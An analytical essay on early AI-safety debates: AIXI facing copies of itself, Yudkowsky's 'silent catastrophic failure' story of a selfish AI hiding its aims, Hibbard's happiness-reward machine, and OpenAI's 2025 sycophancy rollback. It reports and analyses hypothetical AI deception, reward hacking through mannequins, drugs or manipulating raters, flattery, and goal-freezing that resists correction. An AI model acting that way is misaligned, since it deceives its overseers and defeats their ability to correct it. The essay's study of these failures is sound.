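The causal theorist is right that defecting would gain 1 or 2 if the copy's move stayed fixed, but an exact copy always makes the same move as the player, so the results of 5 and 0 never occur. That seems to me a good reason to cooperate with an exact copy, though a much weaker one with a player who is merely similar. An upload who accepted the causal argument would defect and do no better than AIXI-tl, so the challenge depends on the uploaded person's decision theory as well as on AIXI's limits.

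### AIXI inside its own world

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) asked whether two AIXIs would come to play well against each other, given that neither is a computable environment for the other. He called the general difficulty "the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems". An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses has no guarantee of learning the truth unless the truth is one of them, and an AIXI's hypotheses do not include another AIXI.

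The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction, whereas ordinary AIXI does learn this world. A player in the repeated copy game faces the same world, apart from the size of the payoffs.

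The failure is a worst case in which Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found that a standard correction, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic world whose rule a computer can calculate. It is still unknown whether the same holds for worlds with an element of chance.

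They prefer a different repair, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI), whose researchers gave AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. An AIXI with such an oracle is one of the things it can form hypotheses about, so it can learn about a copy of itself as it learns about anything else. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies the same device to Self-AIXI, an agent that has to predict its own future behaviour.

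Meulemans and colleagues went further and gave their agents hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, because the description needs the code only once. An agent that gives shorter descriptions more weight therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble it. The link between copies that AIXI lacked thus follows from AIXI's own preference for simple explanations.

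This supports Yudkowsky's 2003 diagnosis that AIXI goes wrong because it is outside the world it models. It gives less support to his conclusion that AIXI's foundations were unsound, since the repairs keep most of them. The repairs also don't cover the case that worried him most. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation, and this leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

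Nate Soares, of the same institute, pressed that point in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, with a game that an agent can win only by rewriting its own program. One reader replied that AIXI-tl could run on a virtual machine that carried out each new program it proposed and then restored AIXI-tl from a backup. Soares thought some variant like this could probably be made useful, but he considered it a backwards way to study self-modification. Hutter seems to have been less troubled by the issue. A reader of *The problem with AIXI* who had discussed the issue with him said that Hutter expected an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, much as people see their own hand holding a pen.

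### From the puzzle to a reason for waiting

Yudkowsky wanted to use AIXI to test people as well as theories. He complained that whenever he found a flaw in an informal plan for AI, its author could dismiss it by saying that some feature added later would fix it. Nobody could do that with AIXI, because its definition was complete. He argued that someone who knew how to build a safe structure into an AI would see at once that AIXI lacked it. He told Goertzel that "if you can't spot deadly structure in AIXI," you don't know how to make Novamente safe.

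Yudkowsky therefore proposed that if he could show that Goertzel's strategy for teaching an AI morality would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not seen this problem, Goertzel should count it as a "practice loss". Goertzel could carry on with Novamente, but should accept that he was not yet ready to try to build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

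Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. He was typing at 90 words a minute between other jobs, and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about Novamente's funding. He said that a few spare moments of thought about AIXI revealed little about what he and his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far more deeply. Yudkowsky answered that "I was feeling really tired that day" was "one of the most likely final epitaphs for the human species".

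I think Goertzel was right about the copy game. Missing the flaw shows that someone has not studied AIXI, which he freely admitted, and the flaw makes AIXI lose reward but endangers no one. A better test is whether someone understands AIXI's dangers. Its only aim is reward, and Hutter himself has written that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. Anyone who plans to teach an AI morality through feedback should be able to explain, however busy they are, why their system would not do the same.

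### The selfish AI

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to wait because he feared what he called silent catastrophic failure. In this scenario, the AI seems to learn everything well, the programmers seem to be making discoveries about morality, and nothing looks wrong until the AI becomes superintelligent and kills everyone as a side effect.

He gave the example of a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself no faster than at a steady pace. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it does not cooperate. The AI behaves well, as the theory predicts. To explain why cooperation benefits the AI, the programmer also has to explain deception, since some forms of cooperation exist to counter it.

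At some point the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that the programmer was wrong to think it would gain more by trading with people than by turning them into computing hardware, and wrong to think its intelligence was growing at a steady pace. It hides both mistakes and presents an attractive theory of a shared economy between humans and AIs. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis. "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium," Yudkowsky wrote, meaning matter arranged to compute. He expected it to take much less time, and said a year only because Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI would improve.

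The story explains well why good behaviour is weak evidence. An AI that cares about people and a selfish one that still needs them will act alike in training, so the programmer's observations fit both. But the story describes only one bad theory, and Goertzel objected that nothing Yudkowsky had written gave even a rough estimate of how likely such an outcome was. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not prove it formally, because it depended on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make, but said that every error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to this kind of failure.

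### Learning by experiment

Goertzel did not claim that an informal theory of AI morality would be enough. He thought a systematic one might be necessary, but he was not sure that anyone knew enough about AGI to write it. He would have to experiment with AGI systems to learn more. He contrasted himself with Legg, who was more hopeful about what mathematical theory could teach. Goertzel expected the mathematics to become really useful only once it developed alongside practical work.

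Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to learn whether he needed a theory, and that a silent failure gives no warning. He wrote that "the really dangerous aspect of not having a model" is that nobody can calculate the danger without one.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would go on to build superhuman AI because the experiments had gone well. It is a weaker argument against running the experiments, which can expose many errors that are not silent, including errors in a theory. Theorists make silent mistakes too, as Yudkowsky had in his 1997 design. He was not asking Goertzel to stop experimenting, so their practical disagreement was about when experiments become dangerous. Goertzel would have time to notice that he was getting close to that point if AI improves slowly, but he might not in a hard takeoff. The game against a copy does not show which of the two to expect.

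Legg objected in 2008 that a group that waits for a theory of Friendliness will come second. His objection also applies to this request. Let *s* be the chance that things go well if Goertzel finishes first, and *r* the chance if he waits and someone else does. Going ahead helps only if *s* is greater than *r*, which is a more exact form of Nesov's reply to Legg. Yudkowsky thought that *s* was close to zero for anyone without a deep theory, because such a person would fail to supply the "critical string". But if Goertzel's rivals had no theory either, *r* was also close to zero, and his waiting would help mainly by giving somebody time to develop one.

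Waiting delays the first superhuman AI if the leading group does it, but not if a group far behind does. In early 2003 Goertzel was still looking for money to build Novamente, so accepting that he was not ready yet would have held up almost no work, though it might have made the funding meeting harder.

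## Would a machine rewarded for human happiness be safe?

Goertzel hoped to learn how to make an AI safe by building one. Hibbard thought he already had a safe design, a learning machine whose reward is human happiness. He defended versions of this idea for about a decade before he found a serious error in it himself.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, rejected the laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov had imagined for robots. Laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to control what the machine values instead, in three steps:

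1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. (In 2003 he added that experts in human behaviour would do the teaching.)
2. Builders hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewards it and human unhappiness punishes it.
3. That machine learns to predict future happiness, and treats its predictions as values too.

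Government regulation would require every powerful machine to work this way. Hibbard expected voters to approve, as they approve of safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

He saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also wanted it to have no interests of its own, because people could not follow its thoughts well enough to notice if those interests conflicted with theirs.

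### Frozen goals

In December 2002 Yudkowsky objected on SL4 that a simple system of this kind would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. He explained on 12 December that such a system judges every action, including rewriting its own code, by its current goals. The reward mechanism exists to change those goals, but a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. The system would therefore delete the mechanism and keep whatever goals it had at that moment.

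Hibbard told Yudkowsky the next day that this was what he wanted. The machine would refuse any change that harmed its values, and would therefore be "locked into serving human happiness". He said that any sane mother would refuse to alter her brain so that she stopped loving her children. He was amused that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that the values might drift.

They seem to have had different machines in mind. Suppose a young AI finds that its jokes make the programmers smile. If reward plants goals in the AI, it now wants to tell jokes for their own sake, and after it freezes it will keep telling them even when people no longer laugh. If the AI wants the reward itself, jokes are only a means, and it will keep its ability to learn because it needs to find out what will make people smile next. Hibbard meant an AI that wants the reward, and his answer is right for that machine.

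Freezing protects a bad definition of the reward as well as a good one. Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover from the programmers' philosophical errors, and what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Hibbard replied that getting what he wanted made him happy. Even if that is true, people can be happy without getting what they want, as a parent would be on hearing a false report that a missing child is safe. On errors in general, Hibbard advised developers to move slowly as they approached a machine that could know billions of people intimately and dominate public debate.

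### Drugs and mannequins

The argument resumed in May 2003 with Hibbard's critique of SIAI. On 11 May he told Yudkowsky that a crude reward could grow into something richer. A baby, he said, first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, then connects these with everything else it learns about her as its mind develops. He expected any truly intelligent AI to do the same with its simple measures of happiness.

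Yudkowsky answered on 29 May that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people, so this was another case of silent failure.

Hibbard replied that only a crude stimulus-response machine would behave like that. An intelligent one, he argued, has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward (the credit assignment problem), and for this it needs a model of the world that predicts long-term effects. Its model would connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never for a second thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

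Hibbard showed that an intelligent machine could tell a mannequin from a person, but not that its reward would depend on the difference. People who drink diet cola enjoy its sweetness even though they know it contains no sugar. Similarly, a machine could know all about mannequins, including how much its builders would hate them, and still make them because its recogniser scores them as happy people. Hibbard loves his wife and listens to her voice to learn how she is, whereas his machine would value the score it gets from her voice.

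Long-term planning makes this worse. Suppose the recogniser awards one point a day for each happy face. Ten billion happy people would earn the machine 3.65 × 10¹⁸ points in a million years. A quintillion mannequins (10¹⁸) would earn as many in less than four days. A machine that plans ahead would build the factory, though a short-sighted one might not. Hibbard later suggested averaging the scores, which removes the reward for adding more faces. But a mannequin with a permanent smile still raises the average if it replaces a person who has bad days.

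Hibbard's better point was that the objection applies to any goal defined by what a machine can sense. He thought SIAI escaped it only by leaving its key words undefined, which gave a loophole to anyone wanting to evade the guidelines. Both sides have a problem here, because a goal precise enough for an inspector to check may also be precise enough for a machine to satisfy in the wrong way.

That October, Yudkowsky (2003) joked about the problem in *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, where role-playing gamers roll three ten-sided dice to find out how their AI went wrong. In one result, the AI grants every spoken request literally, even if the speaker didn't mean it as a wish. In another, it treats people exactly as they expect it to, regardless of what they want.

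### The smiley faces of 2006

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and such pictures would certainly not fool it. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the scenario contradicted itself, because it needed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He put this down to Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason".

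The scenario is consistent under Hibbard's 2001 design, in which simple machines learn to recognise happiness and the builders then make that recogniser permanent. A machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy comes later and has no reason to correct the recogniser. Yudkowsky made a similar point on 6 June, arguing that because the AI is the code, nobody hands it the code to check and return if the code does the wrong thing.

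On 12 June Yudkowsky drew a distinction between telling two pictures apart and classifying them. A program can tell them apart by comparing pixels. To sort pictures into "happy" and "not happy" it needs a rule, and many rules fit the same examples. For instance, there are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of sorting them into two groups. If a teacher labels ten, the learner can still sort the other six in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all consistent with the teacher's labels. In *Magical Categories*, a later essay on the dispute, Yudkowsky did the calculation for pictures 256 pixels square. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number.

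The examples used to teach an AI about smiles would include frowns and cats, but no molecular smiley faces, since nobody could make one yet. Yudkowsky told a story about an army neural network meant to spot tanks that instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He admitted in the essay that he had never found an original source for the story, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of it.

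In his best reply, on 15 June, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that people agree about categories well enough to understand one another, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. People agree very clearly that a tiny smiley face is not a human. The counting argument alone can't refute this, because if it could, it would also show that children never learn the word "dog". But children are born with much the same habits of generalising as their teachers, whereas a machine's builders have to supply those habits.

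Evidence from later image recognisers supports both men. The recognisers sort ordinary new photographs much as people would. But in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for pictures that would score as highly as possible. They found some that look like static to people but that a network labels as familiar objects with near certainty. A machine that maximises a recogniser's score does the same kind of search.

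Yudkowsky then supposed that the recogniser accepted exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak AI would have to please its programmers to get those smiles. He wrote that a superintelligent AI would tear off people's faces, wire them into a permanent smile and start making copies. This objection is stronger than the one about smiley faces, because the reward is still wrong even when the recogniser works perfectly.

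Robin Lee Powell, another list member, made the same point in a different way, saying on 7 June that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would recognise this as "long-term life satisfaction", which he now wanted the AI to promote. He asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do this to them against their wishes. Powell answered that the AI cared only about making people happy, whereas "*I* care about what people say they want".

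### What Hibbard changed

Hibbard had already revised the design in a 2004 paper, which proposed two learning processes that would run together. One learns to recognise people and their happiness and is rewarded by their agreement. The other learns how to act and is rewarded by that happiness. On 7 June 2006 he told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition but kept long-term human happiness as the basic value. He also listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas, including that the AI should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would never gain by killing unhappy people.

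Because the revised recogniser keeps learning, people can correct it when something new turns up. However, the machine can win those people's agreement either by being right or by manipulating them. Yudkowsky thought the machine would simply mass-produce something that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged a problem of this kind, in which the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said the error ran through his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and now called it moot. But the error he admitted is very close to the other half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, since a drug is one way to make people easier to satisfy.

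Hibbard's new design, in the paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, won a prize from SIAI itself (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). Hibbard (2019) explained the design in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. A first agent learns a model of the world, including what each person values, without acting. A second agent then chooses actions by having its models of present-day people rate possible futures. Models of people who are not drugged would therefore rate a future full of drugged and contented people. This largely answers Powell's objection, though no real computer could run the design, and Hibbard left open how people would rate futures in which their own values had changed.

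### A model that learned to please

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI released the update after its own tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

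A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer helped someone, just as a smile is evidence that someone is happy. In both cases the machine is rewarded for the evidence rather than the help or happiness itself. The episode shows that this can go wrong even if real people give the ratings and the system recognises those ratings perfectly.

The episode is weaker evidence about Hibbard's own machine. Users were rating single replies, which is close to the loop of immediate rewards he had ruled out, and the ratings were only one of several changes. The failure was also not silent, since users noticed it within days and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding its aims.

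### Who should decide?

Hibbard said that his 2001 column was mainly about the politics of safe AI. In his May 2003 critique, he argued that corporations would build AIs to value profit and governments would build them to value military power. He thought the dangerous machines would be the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. He argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests.

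Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that represented all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that someone with that skill would use it for anything as petty as profit. People without the skill, he said, would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they picked. He also denied that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He said he could write guidelines for judging safety only for researchers who understood the problem well enough to write them unaided.

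Hibbard pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear power. On 26 May he added that designers would have to convince the regulators, many of whom would be very smart. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, which would give the public time to react. He agreed that regulation would come too late if the change was too fast for that. So this dispute, like Goertzel's, depended partly on the speed of AI progress.

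Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet been able to name one. Hibbard drafted a rule three days later. It required any artefact that learned and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second to have "human happiness" as its "only initial reinforcement value". He guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵, about 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest supercomputer.

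In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters and stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy. A milder version would license private projects and put inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard also listed developments that could defeat the plan, such as Novamente reaching human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second.

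Yudkowsky thought the draft would make things worse, because it would legally require the reward that he expected to kill everyone. He wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and he treated Hibbard's rule as an example of the fatal mistakes that democracies would make. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard replied that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

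In a note added below his critique, Hibbard accused SIAI's side of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and compared them with Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He cited two messages as examples. In one, Samantha Atkins, a list member, said that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, which does sound like contempt. The other was Yudkowsky's message about Congress, which is about what legislators are able to judge, not whose interests should count.

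But Hibbard was right to ask what the alternative was. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he found it hard to imagine SIAI building true AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and large companies did go on to build the most powerful systems. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked whether SIAI meant to build true AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce a friendly design.

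If Congress had passed Hibbard's rule in 2003, the law would have required a reward in which Hibbard himself found a serious error nine years later. This supports Yudkowsky's distrust of legislation, although an expert made the error. But it is no reason to have trusted SIAI's design instead, because by June 2006 Yudkowsky could think of almost no positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

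Hibbard's proposal to limit computing power has held up better, because such limits work even if nobody knows the right design. Yudkowsky now supports much stricter limits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and said governments should be ready to enforce it by destroying illegal data centres. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. One such chip performs at least about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so Hibbard's guess from 2003 would have set the limit at roughly one chip.

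Hibbard wanted governments to supervise the building of a superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want them to prevent it. Yudkowsky can support a halt and still doubt that officials could tell a safe design from a fatal one, because inspectors enforcing the halt would only have to find and count the chips.
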